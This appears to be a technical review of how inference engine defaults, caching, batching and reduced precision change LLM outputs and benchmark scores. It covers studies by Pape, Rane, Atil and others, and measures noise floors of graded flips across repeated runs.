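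Records of real faults also show that a symptom reveals little about its cause. The University of Washington's *Ekka* (2026), a system for diagnosing errors that cause no crash or warning, draws on a study of such errors in vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, at 43.8 percent, was plausible text that scored worse on benchmarks. The causes were in the engine's framework (30.6 percent), the model implementation (25.5 percent), the kernels (24.5 percent) and numerical precision alone (19.4 percent). These are shares of known faults, not of all differences between engines. *Ekka* looks for the source of an error by comparing the faulty engine with a trusted reference implementation.

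*DiFR* addresses the related problem of how a customer can check that a provider ran a model correctly. It compares the generated tokens with the predictions of a trusted reference that uses the same random seed. This is difficult because harmless rounding differences cause some mismatches even when the provider is honest.

### Extra start tokens and a repetition penalty

To find the causes, Pape and colleagues changed one setting at a time for three of the models on GSM8K and GPQA. The largest effects came from defaults that altered the prompt or the choice of tokens.

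The first was an extra start token, which marks the beginning of a text. The researchers had already applied each model's chat template and told Ollama to use the prompt as it was. Ollama added a start token anyway, and LMDeploy added one for R1-Distill-Qwen. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use such a token.

The second was Ollama's default repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. In its usual form, the penalty divides the positive logits of recently used tokens by 1.1, so a logit of 22 becomes 20. This change of 2 is 128 times the FP16 rounding step for logits of this size. Mathematical reasoning has to repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty could plausibly harm it.

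The table shows how many percentage points each correction added.

| Correction | Model | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, no extra start token | Llama 3.1 8B | +8.34 | +4.55 |
| Ollama, no extra start token | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +7.35 | +2.02 |
| LMDeploy, no extra start token | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +4.70 | 0 |
| Ollama, no repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.67 | +2.02 |
| Ollama, no repetition penalty | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.67 | +1.52 |
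| Ollama, no repetition penalty | Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 |

For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the gains from the two corrections to Ollama add up to 10.01 points, almost exactly its 9.93-point deficit. For R1-Distill-Qwen, they add up to 19.02 points, more than the 16.60-point deficit. Some questions probably fail if either fault is present, so the separate gains can't be added.

Without the extra token, R1-Distill-Qwen scored 78.24 percent on GSM8K under LMDeploy, the same as under llama.cpp and SGLang. The five scores other than Ollama's then lie within 0.23 points of each other, or three questions. Once the prompts match, the choice among these five engines hardly affects this model's total score.

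The GPQA gains are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 scored between 22 and 26 percent on GPQA, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The 4.55-point gain amounts to nine questions, and it raised the model's score above its score under the reference.

The penalty may also explain why Ollama's outputs were so much shorter. Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding can make R1-Distill-Qwen repeat itself, and an output stuck in such a loop continues to the token limit. A penalty would break some of these loops and shorten those outputs, but it would also damage the reasoning in others.

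Hidden settings have also distorted comparisons between commercial providers. The software developer Simon Willison describes a case in which Microsoft's Azure scored 80 percent with an open 120-billion-parameter model, notably below other providers. An older version of vLLM had ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort.

### Caching, CUDA graphs and ties

The other changes affect only the arithmetic or the handling of ties:

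- Prefix caching stores an engine's results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them. The engine then processes the prompt in pieces, which can change the order of addition.
- CUDA graphs record a series of GPU operations and replay them together to save time. Replaying identical operations shouldn't change the result, so switching the graphs off probably also changed which kernels ran.
- When two tokens have exactly the same logit, PyTorch picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy's choice depends on which parallel thread finishes first.

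The next table gives the change in accuracy for Llama 3.1, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 4B, in that order.

| Change | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, no prefix caching | −0.07 / +0.46 / +0.22 | −0.51 / −0.51 / −0.51 |
| Ollama, no prefix caching | −1.06 / −0.46 / −0.23 | +1.01 / +3.54 / −1.01 |
| SGLang, no prefix caching | −0.38 / +0.30 / −0.15 | +0.51 / −0.50 / +1.01 |
| vLLM, no prefix caching | +0.46 / 0 / +0.20 | 0 / +0.50 / +0.04 |
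| SGLang, no CUDA graphs | 0 / 0 / 0 | +1.52 / 0 / 0 |
| vLLM, no CUDA graphs | +0.15 / +0.15 / +0.13 | −0.51 / −1.52 / +1.05 |
| LMDeploy, ties as in PyTorch | −0.45 / +0.08 / 0 | 0 / −3.54 / −0.50 |

Of the 42 changes, 17 are gains, 16 are losses and 9 are zero, though individual predictions still changed in those 9 cases.

The two largest accuracy shifts, 3.54 points each, are net changes of seven GPQA questions. A net change of seven is typical when about 49 grades, a quarter of the benchmark, flip at random. These shifts are therefore weak evidence that prefix caching lowers R1-Distill-Qwen's accuracy or that LMDeploy's way of breaking ties raises it.

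Thread scheduling could change how LMDeploy breaks ties and so make repeated runs differ. But the model's GPQA score under LMDeploy was the same for all twelve seeds, so the same thread probably determined the outcome nearly every time.

Other caches can also change the arithmetic. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared FP16 generation with and without the key-value cache. The two methods add numbers in different orders, and their tokens diverged repeatably for three open models on GSM8K.

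Pape and colleagues also compared the engines' intermediate results layer by layer. They found that the numerical differences built up gradually through the model rather than coming from any single layer.

### Other batch sizes, GPUs and temperatures

Pape and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with Llama 3.1 and R1-Distill-Qwen under other conditions. With a batch size of four, the differences between engines persisted, and scores under vLLM and SGLang shifted slightly. On L40 GPUs, the largest gap was 17.2 points instead of 16.6. The gaps also persisted with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

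The researchers conclude from the L40 results that the divergence comes from software, not from a particular GPU design. This is convincing for the largest gaps, because an extra start token or a repetition penalty has much the same effect on any GPU. The L40 results are only weak evidence about the smaller numerical differences, which could depend on the GPU without noticeably changing the largest gap.

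The comparison also included JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark that measures how often adversarial prompts get a model to give harmful answers. Llama 3.1 resisted consistently, with 2 percent of attacks succeeding under vLLM. R1-Distill-Qwen's attack success rate was 51.8 percent under vLLM and varied by 8.9 percentage points across the engines.

This shows that a safety score from one engine may not hold exactly on another, but it doesn't show that some engines make the model safer. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests. If the test used each once and 20 percent of the outcomes flipped at random between engines, a gap of about 8 points would be typical. The hidden defaults could also have contributed, but the tests of individual settings covered only GSM8K and GPQA.

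### How often papers name their engine

Readers can allow for such differences only if they know which engine a paper used. Pape and colleagues identified 200 inference engines and services, of which 121 run on the user's own machines. They collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to pick out 9,018 that ran open text-generation models.

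Of these, 6,761 papers (75 percent) linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 without a link, 820 (36 percent) named their inference engine. Another 460 papers linked to repositories that were deleted, empty or without source code, and 180 of those named their engine. Across both groups, 37 percent of papers named it. The survey doesn't give the share for papers with working code, so the overall share can't be calculated.

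Of the 5,638 repositories that contained code, 3,860 (68 percent) listed the software they required. The paper reports 63 percent because its total includes the unusable repositories. The counts are approximate, because the language model's decisions matched a manual check in 88 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the task.

A list of required software may omit version numbers, and it usually won't include an engine's default settings. Pape and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the engine and its version, the decoding parameters, how they applied the chat template and the relevant optimisation settings. They also recommend publishing the score for each question, which would let others count graded flips directly. For the faults they found in Ollama and LMDeploy, the most useful record would have been the exact prompt tokens and decoding parameters the engine used, because they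 had set the prompt correctly and the software then changed it.

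## Serving features measured against the noise of reordering requests

Pape and colleagues tested serving features such as prefix caching on one request at a time, a setup in which most repeated runs gave exactly the same score. On a server that batches requests, some grades change between runs even if every setting stays the same, so researchers have to compare a feature's effect with that noise. In *Exact on Paper*, the independent researcher Sharven Rane made this comparison for nine changes to vLLM's settings.

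### Nine changes and five reference runs

Rane ran a single model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, in BF16 with greedy decoding on one consumer GPU, an RTX 5070 Ti. The 3,380 test items were 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 500 from MATH500, 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and 421 programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. Rane sent all of a benchmark's requests to vLLM together, and vLLM processed up to 128 at a time.

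The reference configuration ran five times. Three runs were restarts, with a fresh process and the same order of requests. The other two used shuffled requests, which changed the batches but no settings. Each of the nine altered configurations differed from the reference in one setting and ran once.

Seven of the changes would leave greedy outputs untouched if arithmetic were exact, so Rane calls them exact features:

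- Prefix caching is on.
- The engine reads long prompts in pieces of at most 512 tokens (chunked prefill).
- The engine processes at most 16 requests at a time.
- CUDA graphs are off.
- Speculative decoding is on, in three versions. The model keeps the proposed tokens that match its own choices. The proposals, three or four tokens at a time, come from repeated phrases in the text (n-gram), a small added network (EAGLE-3) or a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters.

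The other two changes reduce precision. One stores the key-value cache in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and the other stores the model's weights in FP8. The usual version of FP8 has 3 stored mantissa bits, compared with 7 in BF16, so its rounding steps are 16 times coarser. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* explains that an FP8 cache fits more tokens in memory, which allows longer texts and higher throughput.

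Serving features that are mathematically exact can still change the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab describes an attention kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. With nothing cached, 128 tokens fill four blocks. If 80 of them are cached, those take three blocks and the 48 new ones take two, so the kernel combines five partial results instead of four. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* accordingly describes that feature as lossless only "up to the precision limits of hardware numerics".

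Rane also graded three runs a second time, and none of the 10,140 grades changed. The engine's counters confirmed that the features were in use.

### From changed texts to changed grades

The table gives the share of items on which two runs of the reference configuration differed.

| | Text | Extracted answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart, same order | 24.56% | 3.01% | 1.38% |
| Shuffled order | 29.00% | 3.57% | 1.72% |

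Of every 100 texts that changed after a shuffle, about 12 had a different answer and 6 a different grade. In one case where the grade changed, all three restarts gave the correct answer to a GSM8K problem, 26. With prefix caching on, the text matched for the first 46 percent of its characters, then had one extra word in a restated sentence, and the calculation that followed gave 13.

About half of the changed answers kept their grade, for example because one wrong number replaced another. Changed answers keep their grade less often when a model chooses from a fixed list. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) compared two such models with versions whose weights had fewer bits. Only 10 to 15 percent of the changed choices went from one wrong option to another, and the rest changed the grade.

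Most of the remaining changes cancel out in the accuracy. A shuffle flipped about 58 grades, but accuracy in both shuffled runs was only 0.22 points, or about 7 items, above the average of the restarts. Independent flips would produce a difference of about this size. With f = 0.0172 and n = 3,380, the formula √(f/2n) gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points for one run's accuracy. The average of three restarts also varies, so the typical difference between a run and that average is 0.16 × √(4/3), or 0.18 points.

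The runs with exact features have similar flip rates, so they provide a further check on the predicted standard deviation of 0.16 points. Together with the two shuffled runs, they give nine accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. A standard deviation estimated from nine values has a relative error of about 25 percent, so 0.19 agrees with the prediction within that error.

### The restart floor and the scheduling floor

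Rane used two noise floors, which are rates of differences between runs when nothing of interest has changed. The restart floor, 1.38 percent, is the graded flip rate averaged over the three pairs of restarts. The scheduling floor, 1.72 percent, is the same rate averaged over the six pairs of one shuffled run and one restart.

For each feature, Rane compared its one run with all three restarts and subtracted a floor:

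excess = flip rate between the feature's run and the restarts − floor

The subtraction happens item by item before averaging, so an item that flips often in every comparison adds little to the excess. Confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the items.

The choice of floor affects the conclusion. Before the main runs, Rane registered a rule for deciding whether exact features flip answers. At least three of the seven had to exceed the restart floor, with a lower 95 percent confidence bound above zero, while accuracy stayed within one point of the reference. Exactly three met these criteria: CUDA graphs off, n-gram speculation and speculation with a draft model. But both shuffled runs also met them without any new feature, so request order alone can produce the excess that the rule detected.

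| Change | Grades flipped | Texts changed | Accuracy change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order, first run | 1.68% | 28.8% | +0.22 |
| Shuffled order, second run | 1.76% | 29.2% | +0.22 |
| Prefix caching on | 1.62% | 29.6% | −0.02 |
| Prompts in pieces of 512 tokens | 1.60% | 29.2% | +0.10 |
| At most 16 requests at a time | 1.47% | 28.5% | −0.23 |
| CUDA graphs off | 1.77% | 31.0% | +0.13 |
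| Speculation, n-gram | 1.78% | 29.5% | −0.02 |
| Speculation, EAGLE-3 | 1.63% | 29.3% | +0.42 |
| Speculation, draft model | 1.68% | 29.0% | +0.28 |
| FP8 key-value cache | 3.36% | 54.2% | +0.13 |
| FP8 weights | 3.38% | 55.4% | −0.29 |

No exact feature measurably exceeds the noise from reordering requests. The largest excess is 0.06 points, with an upper bound of 0.33, so a small additional effect remains possible. The ranking of the seven features means little, because each ran only once and the flip rate between two plain restarts ranged from 0.74 to 1.83 percent.

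These floors were measured in one set-up. Rane expects a higher floor in real traffic, where request arrival times also vary. Blagojevich and Sunderland found lower floors with models that choose a single option instead of writing long text. Restarting vLLM changed between 0 and 22 of 2,400 choices, depending on the model and number format. Restarting llama.cpp, which handled one request at a time, changed none.

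A feature's effect is easier to detect when repeated runs without it give identical outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested prefix caching with one request at a time, on tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. Without caching, repeated runs always matched exactly. In llama.cpp, turning caching on changed 37.4 percent of the task runs of a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, and 82.5 percent with 4-bit weights. Near ties were only about 1.2 times as common at lower precision, but the shifts in token margins grew 4.9-fold between 16-bit and 3-bit weights. Prefix caching therefore changes outputs by itself, but its effect did not show on Rane's busy server, where batching was already changing about as many outputs.

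### The 8-bit cache

The FP8 cache flips 3.36 percent of grades, about twice the scheduling floor. The excess over the floor is 1.65 points, with a lower bound of 1.19, so noise is not a plausible explanation. But accuracy changes by only 0.13 points. Compared with the first restart, 63 items go from wrong to right and 61 from right to wrong.

Losses and gains balance, even though the model answers 86 percent of the items correctly, because wrong answers are corrected at a higher rate than right ones are lost. In Rane's test, about 2 percent of the right answers became wrong and about 13 percent of the wrong ones became right. According to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which examined the same pattern in compressed models, right answers tend to have wider margins and therefore change less often. On a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes also has roughly a one in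 three chance of becoming right.

Gains and losses must balance on average between two runs of the same configuration, because the choice of reference run is arbitrary. They need not balance when precision is reduced. When Blagojevich and Sunderland stored the weights of their larger model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, 762 of 31,275 answers got worse and 560 got better. With Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, 436 got worse and 430 got better, so accuracy hardly changed.

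Developers who judge the FP8 cache by average accuracy rate it favourably. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues tested larger models on reasoning benchmarks and found losses of at most 1 to 2 points. They consider the FP8 cache ready to be the default starting point for many deployments with long texts. Averages can also expose serious faults. In a search task with texts of 128,000 tokens, the FP8 cache had cut accuracy from 91 to 13 percent, and a kernel fix restored it to 89.

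These results are compatible with Rane's. An operator who cares about average quality can reasonably use the FP8 cache, particularly with random sampling, where answers vary between runs anyway. But if the same requests need to stay correct after an update, the operator should treat enabling it as a lossy change, as Rane recommends.

The flip rates by benchmark show where the loss of precision is easiest to detect.

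| Benchmark | Shuffled order | Exact features | FP8 cache | FP8 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.31–1.59% | 1.39–1.79% | 2.48% | 2.53% |
| MATH500 | 5.87–6.27% | 4.53–6.53% | 6.60% | 7.13% |
| MMLU | 0.32–0.41% | 0.15–0.41% | 2.63% | 2.57% |
| HumanEval | 0.41–1.42% | 0.41–1.02% | 4.88% | 2.64% |
| MBPP | 0.78–1.43% | 1.04–1.82% | 3.89% | 4.54% |

MATH500 has 15 percent of the items but about half of the grade flips from shuffling. The FP8 cache adds few flips there, probably because most of these long outputs diverge anyway, which leaves few for a larger disturbance to change. On MMLU, where outputs are shorter, the cache flips about seven times as many grades as shuffling does, and MMLU accounts for almost half of the cache's total excess flips over shuffling. A benchmark with short outputs is therefore a more sensitive test of a real change than one with long derivations.

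### Batch-invariant mode as a control

Rane repeated all fourteen runs in vLLM's batch-invariant mode (VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1). The three restarts and the two shuffled runs gave identical texts on all 3,380 items, so both noise floors were zero. All seven exact features also reproduced every text. With no changes in 3,380 items, the true rate of changed texts for each feature is below 0.09 percent with 95 percent confidence.

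The flips under ordinary kernels must therefore have come from arithmetic that depends on the batch. EAGLE-3's accuracy gain of 0.42 points had a 90 percent confidence interval that excluded zero, but speculation itself cannot have made the model more accurate, because it changes no text in batch-invariant mode.

The two reductions in precision still flip grades, 3.43 percent of them with FP8 weights and 3.91 percent, or 132 items, with the FP8 cache. With the cache, 58 items improve and 74 worsen, so accuracy falls by 0.47 points. This imbalance could easily be chance, but the 90 percent interval extends to a loss of 1.02 points, so the test can't confirm that accuracy stays within one point.

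A flip rate clearly above the scheduling floor is good evidence that a feature has an effect, but the flip rate in batch-invariant mode is a much better estimate of the effect's size. In that mode, which removes batch noise, the FP8 cache flips 3.91 percent of grades. Under ordinary kernels, scheduling alone flips 1.72 percent, and adding the cache raises the rate to 3.36 percent. That excess of 1.65 points is less than half the cache's effect without batch noise. The combined rate is lower than the sum of the separate rates, about 5.6 percent, because both causes act mainly on the same fragile items, and an output that has already diverged can't diverge again.

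The zero floor may not hold for other models or GPUs. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits from vLLM's batch-invariant mode. For Llama-3.1-8B, all matched to the last bit. For Gemma 3 4B with the same attention kernels, only 193 of 296 matched when the batch changed, and none of 90 matched when the prompt was split into different chunks. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of models tested with this mode.

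In *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, vLLM contributor monishver11 traced a failure that did change tokens. Even with batch-invariant mode on, outputs with and without speculative decoding sometimes diverged on L4 GPUs, in one case at token 33. The final layer and a normalisation step were still using kernels that depended on the batch. vLLM's regular tests of the mode had missed the normalisation problem because on L4s they ran without the compiler that caused it. On A100s, the same comparison passed all 20 times.

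Anyone who uses the mode as a control should therefore first restart the server and shuffle the requests, as Rane did, and check that no text changes. The noise floor is zero only while the mode is on, so a feature that passes the test can still flip grades on a server with ordinary kernels, about as often as shuffling does.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode slowed generation by only about 4 percent in Rane's tests, but this figure is rough because other jobs were using the same GPU. Other researchers measured larger slowdowns. Qin and colleagues built an engine that generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as the batch-invariant mode but more slowly than vLLM's normal mode, so the batch-invariant mode was at least a quarter slower than the normal mode in their tests. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) protects a request by always processing it in a batch of the same shape. vLLM's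 batch-invariant mode took 2.15 to 2.22 times as long as the faster version of this method.

### A pass-or-fail gate

Rane turned the comparison into a program that decides whether a changed configuration is acceptable. It applies two tests:

1. Accuracy passes if the 90 percent confidence interval of its change lies within one point of zero.
2. The flip rate passes if the upper 95 percent bound of its excess over the floor is at most 0.5 points. It fails if the lower bound is above 0.5, and is inconclusive otherwise.

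A configuration must pass both tests. A useful gate must also accept an unchanged configuration. To check this, Rane treated each of the three restarts in turn as the candidate, with the other two as the reference, and the second restart failed.

The reason is that some pairs of restarts differ much more than others. Grades differed on 62 items between the first and second restarts and on 25 between the first and third. The average floor of 1.38 percent implies 53 for the second and third. When the second restart is the candidate, the floor is the 25 differences between the first and third. The candidate differs from those two on an average of 57.5 items, which exceeds the floor by 32.5 items, or 0.96 points, while the tolerance is only about 17 items.

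This was more than ordinary variation from item to item. The three counts imply that 70 items did not get the same grade in all three restarts. The second restart differed from the other two on 45 of them, the first on 17 and the third on 8. If the items had varied independently, each restart would have differed from the other two on about 23. Perhaps the first and third happened to form similar batches for much of the run.

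Blagojevich and Sunderland found the same pattern when they started one 4-bit model three times. The second and third instances differed from each other on 4 of 2,400 choices, but each differed from the first on 22. The first instance had compiled its programs from scratch and processed a longer series of requests, while the later two had loaded saved programs. The researchers could not tell which of these differences mattered.

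Resampling the items can't capture such differences between whole runs, so the gate's confidence intervals are too narrow. Rane's fix is to use at least three reference runs, including shuffled ones, which gives a steadier floor. Three runs are still few for estimating how much runs vary, and Blagojevich and Sunderland plan to use at least five.

With all three restarts as the reference, both FP8 configurations fail the gate. Chunked prefill and the limit of 16 requests pass, while the other five exact features and both shuffled runs are inconclusive, in large part because the gate uses the restart floor. With Rane's published bounds for the scheduling floor, the gate would pass all seven exact features at the same tolerance and still fail both FP8 configurations. In batch-invariant mode, the gate passes every unchanged configuration and every exact feature, and fails both FP8 configurations.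 One run of each configuration is enough in this mode.

### Predicting which items flip

Flips occur mostly on items where the model was often close to a tie between tokens. For each output of the first restart, Rane calculated the 10th percentile of the token margins. In 89 percent of comparisons between an item that flips under an exact feature and one that doesn't, the item that flips has the lower value. The tenth of items with the lowest values contains 70 percent of these flips. The flip rate is roughly 12 percent in this group and 0.5 percent among the rest.

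The smallest margin in an output is a worse predictor, at 79 percent. Because vLLM returned the log-probabilities at BF16 precision, this margin is exactly zero for 38 percent of the items and can't rank the most fragile ones.

The 10th percentile predicts flips from restarts and shuffles equally well, but it predicts flips from FP8 less well, at 78 percent. FP8 is a larger disturbance, so it also overturns choices with moderate margins. Blagojevich and Sunderland saw a similar difference between formats. The original version of their smaller model gave its chosen option a probability below 70 percent on 16.3 percent of the questions. These questions accounted for all of the flips from the mildest 8-bit compression, but only 86 percent of those from NVFP4.

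For generated text, however, the margin adds little to output length as a predictor of flips. Length alone has an 88 percent chance of identifying the item that flips, almost as high as the margin's. Longer outputs tend to have lower 10th-percentile margins, and they also give a changed token more chances to alter the result. An operator could therefore find the requests most at risk by looking for the longest outputs.

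## Three further comparisons of changed outputs and total scores

Rane controlled the server and so could switch off the noise from batching. Customers of a commercial service can only resend the same request and compare the replies.

### Repeated requests to hosted models

Atil and colleagues compared changed outputs and total scores in August 2024, ten months before Yuan and colleagues published their hardware comparison. They tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks with 100 to 282 questions each. They ran each model five times on each task, with a temperature of zero, a fixed random seed and a few solved examples in each prompt.

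They measured agreement across all five runs in the raw text (TARr@5) and in the extracted answer (TARa@5). On one history question, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced "The answer is (A)" in one run and added the first words of option A in another, so the texts differed but the extracted answers were the same. The table gives the results for 100 college mathematics questions, in percent.

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Median | Highest | TARa@5 | TARr@5 |
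|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 32 | 33 | 99 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 71 | 77 | 63 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 50 | 55 | 39 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 19 | 23 | 29 | 65 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 31 | 32 | 32 | 75 | 49 |

Llama-3-70B's answers changed at least once on 61 of the 100 questions, but its accuracy varied by 7 points. Mixtral's answers changed on 25 questions, and its accuracy varied by 1 point. GPT-4o was run five times on 165 questions about European history. It produced the same text all five times for only 1 percent of the questions, but its answers agreed on 99 percent, and its accuracy was 92 percent in every run.

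The widest range in any of the 40 combinations was 10 points, which occurred twice. One case is Llama-3-8B's range in the table. Its answers changed on 35 questions. If each of those answers were independently as likely to be right as wrong in every run, the typical range over five runs would be about 7 points, so 10 points is not remarkable as the largest of 40 ranges. The other case is Mixtral on a task about geometric shapes, where its median accuracy was 32 percent, its maximum 33 and its minimum 23. That looks more like one unusual run than like answers changing independently.

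In the April 2025 revision, Atil and colleagues increased the number of runs to ten and added prompts without solved examples. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points. The revision also reports BestAcc and WorstAcc, which combine all ten runs question by question. For Mixtral, they were as far apart as 75 and 3 percent, though no single run had either score. For GPT-4o on the college mathematics questions without solved examples, they were 85 and 41 percent, and the median run scored 59.

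Agreement falls as N grows because a single deviating run is enough to break it, and each further run is another chance for that to happen. If a question's possible outputs have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and the runs are independent, the probability that all N runs agree is

q₁^N + q₂^N + …

Suppose a question gets one answer in 90 percent of runs and another in 10 percent. The probability that all runs agree is 82 percent for two runs, 59 percent for five and 35 percent for ten. If half the questions in a benchmark behave like this and the rest never change, the agreement rate is 91 percent for two runs, 80 percent for five and 67 percent for ten. With more runs, it approaches 50 percent, the share of questions that never change. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

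In 2024, GPT-4o's five texts matched on 15 percent of the logic puzzles, while in the revision all ten matched on 36.8 percent. More runs can't raise the rate, so something else must have changed. It could be the model behind the name, the provider's hardware and load, or the details of the prompts, for example, but a customer can't tell which.

In the revision, GPT-3.5 Turbo's texts agree on 97.2 percent of questions in a task about humorous names, but its answers agree on only 95.6 percent. Identical texts should give identical answers, so either the two values are swapped or the answer extraction wasn't deterministic.

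The evidence that accuracies are not normally distributed is much weaker than Atil and colleagues' p-value suggests. They ran a standard test of normality on 20 scores and reported a p-value below one in a billion. Even the most lopsided set of 20 scores gives a p-value of about one in 200,000 when compared with a normal distribution that has the same mean and spread. The test probably compared the raw scores with a normal distribution that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that comparison would reject normality for almost any set of accuracies. Their charts do, however, show skewed scores.

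The published version is *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025). The added words about hosting matter because a model the researchers ran locally, without a provider's optimisations, was deterministic. This fits the later explanation based on server load, but the experiment couldn't separate load from other features of the hosted services.

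### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with every token masked. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens at once, keeps some predictions, usually the most probable ones, and leaves the rest for later steps. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, each with 8 billion parameters.

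The first-divergence position suits these models poorly because the leftmost difference between two runs may not be the earliest. Suppose two runs pick different tokens at position 30, and this leads to different tokens at position 5 a few steps later. The first-divergence position is 5, but the runs first diverged at position 30. The step at which two runs first keep different tokens would be a better measure of when they diverged. In some of the programming tests, LLaDA-1.5 filled 512 tokens in blocks of 32 from left to right, so the first-divergence position would at least identify the first block that differs. The multiple-choice tests have no first-divergence position because the software compares scores for the given options and generates no text.

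Fang and colleagues instead match each item with itself across all K configurations. Their main measure, D_corr, is the graded flip rate averaged over all pairs of configurations. D_out is the same rate for the outputs themselves, meaning the chosen option or the exact program text. A third measure, V_item, is the variance of an item's grade across configurations, averaged over items. Because grades are only right or wrong, it contains the same information as D_corr:

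D_corr = V_item × 2K/(K − 1)

The total scores don't reflect many of the output changes between four A100s and four H100s. The table converts the published rates into numbers of problems, with LLaDA first and LLaDA-1.5 second.

| Benchmark | Problems | Outputs changed | Grades changed | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 9 / 15 | 9 / 15 | 3 / 1 |
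| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 1,267 | 8 / 32 | 8 / 32 | 0 / 2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 15 / 7 | 11 / 6 | 3 / 4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 55 / 90 | 5 / 16 | 5 / 6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 169 / 197 | 23 / 24 | 1 / 16 |

On WinoGrande, LLaDA's total was the same on both GPU types, although eight grades changed, four from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. For LLaDA-1.5, 32 grades changed, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Most of the changed programs kept their grade, as did most of the changed texts in Rane's test.

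Some changes don't affect the grade because both answers are wrong. In a question about which trait a boy most likely inherited, the right answer was his height. LLaDA chose his intelligence in BF16 and FP16, and the scar on his cheek with 8-bit integers.

On MBPP, 23 of LLaDA's grades changed but the net change was only one, apparently the clearest case of cancellation. Fang and colleagues caution that these changes can't be attributed to the GPU alone, because batch size also differed, at 1 in some runs and 32 in others. The same problem affects two comparisons of LLaDA's decoding settings on HumanEval. Fang and colleagues also note that their older result files don't record every setting. For LLaDA-1.5 on MBPP, 20 of the 24 changed grades went in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 650 comparisons. This may be another sign of an unrecorded difference, or it could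 be a real effect of the GPU.

For multiple-choice questions, the software averages many randomised passes and can process several of them in one batch. When only this batch size changed, two runs of LLaDA-1.5 on PIQA disagreed on 12.29 percent of answers. Changing the number format, even to 8-bit integers, led to disagreement on only 0.62 percent. In a separate test, ten runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 12.12 percent, almost the same rate as for batch size. The batch size therefore probably affected answers by changing which random numbers each pass used, and rounding probably had little to do with it. With the same seed and settings, ten runs gave identical results on both PIQA and HumanEval.

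The paper also charts a "sample-level" standard deviation that is easy to misread. It averages each item's grades over the configurations and measures how much these averages differ between items. For LLaDA on WinoGrande across the two GPU types, it is 0.440. A model with the same 73 percent accuracy and no changed grades would have 0.442, because it would still get some questions right and others wrong. Instability lowers this number by moving items' averages away from 0 and 1. Fang and colleagues explain that it measures differences between items, but for two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B, they report only this measure and total scores. Qwen2.5's accuracy on PIQA was the same on both GPU types, and readers can't tell from the published figures whether any of its answers changed.

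### The same requests on a second GPU

Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*, compared prompts found by automated search with short instructions, some of them written by language models. They also ran a version of Qwen3-1.7B, trained further on questions about ageing and health, first on an RTX 5090 and later on an RTX PRO 6000, which has the same chip architecture. Both runs used the same requests, the same software environment and vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

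The outputs differed in 20,793 of the 36,080 calls in the main test (57.6 percent), and in 58.2 percent of a smaller set. This doesn't contradict vLLM's guarantee of batch invariance, which covers only a fixed deployment. A fifth of the calls used a setting that produced only two or three tokens on average. If none of those outputs differed, 72 percent of the longer ones did. The other four settings gave the model similar requests with different limits on its reasoning, so greedy decoding often produced the same text several times, and the calls are not independent evidence.

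Accuracy differed by at most 0.010, or one percentage point, in any combination of setting and benchmark. Xu and colleagues don't report how many grades changed, but their confidence intervals allow an estimate. If d is the difference in accuracy over n questions and SE its standard error, the graded flip rate is

f ≈ n × SE² + d²

On 799 MMLU-Pro exam questions, with a limit of 512 tokens, accuracy fell by 0.8 points (95 percent interval −2.0 to +0.5). These figures imply a flip rate of about 3 percent, or roughly 25 questions, with a net loss of six correct answers.

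The researchers also rechecked nine endpoints, which are comparisons with a decision rule fixed in advance. All nine verdicts stayed the same in both the main test and the smaller set. This is weak evidence of stability, because six of the rules used a margin of five points and the accuracies moved by no more than one point. Two of the nine verdicts were only that the model had hit the token limit too rarely for the endpoint to apply, and one was "inconclusive" both times. On GSM8K, the model solved only 7 percent of the problems, so few correct answers could become wrong. The researchers did not rerun the other ten endpoints for this model.

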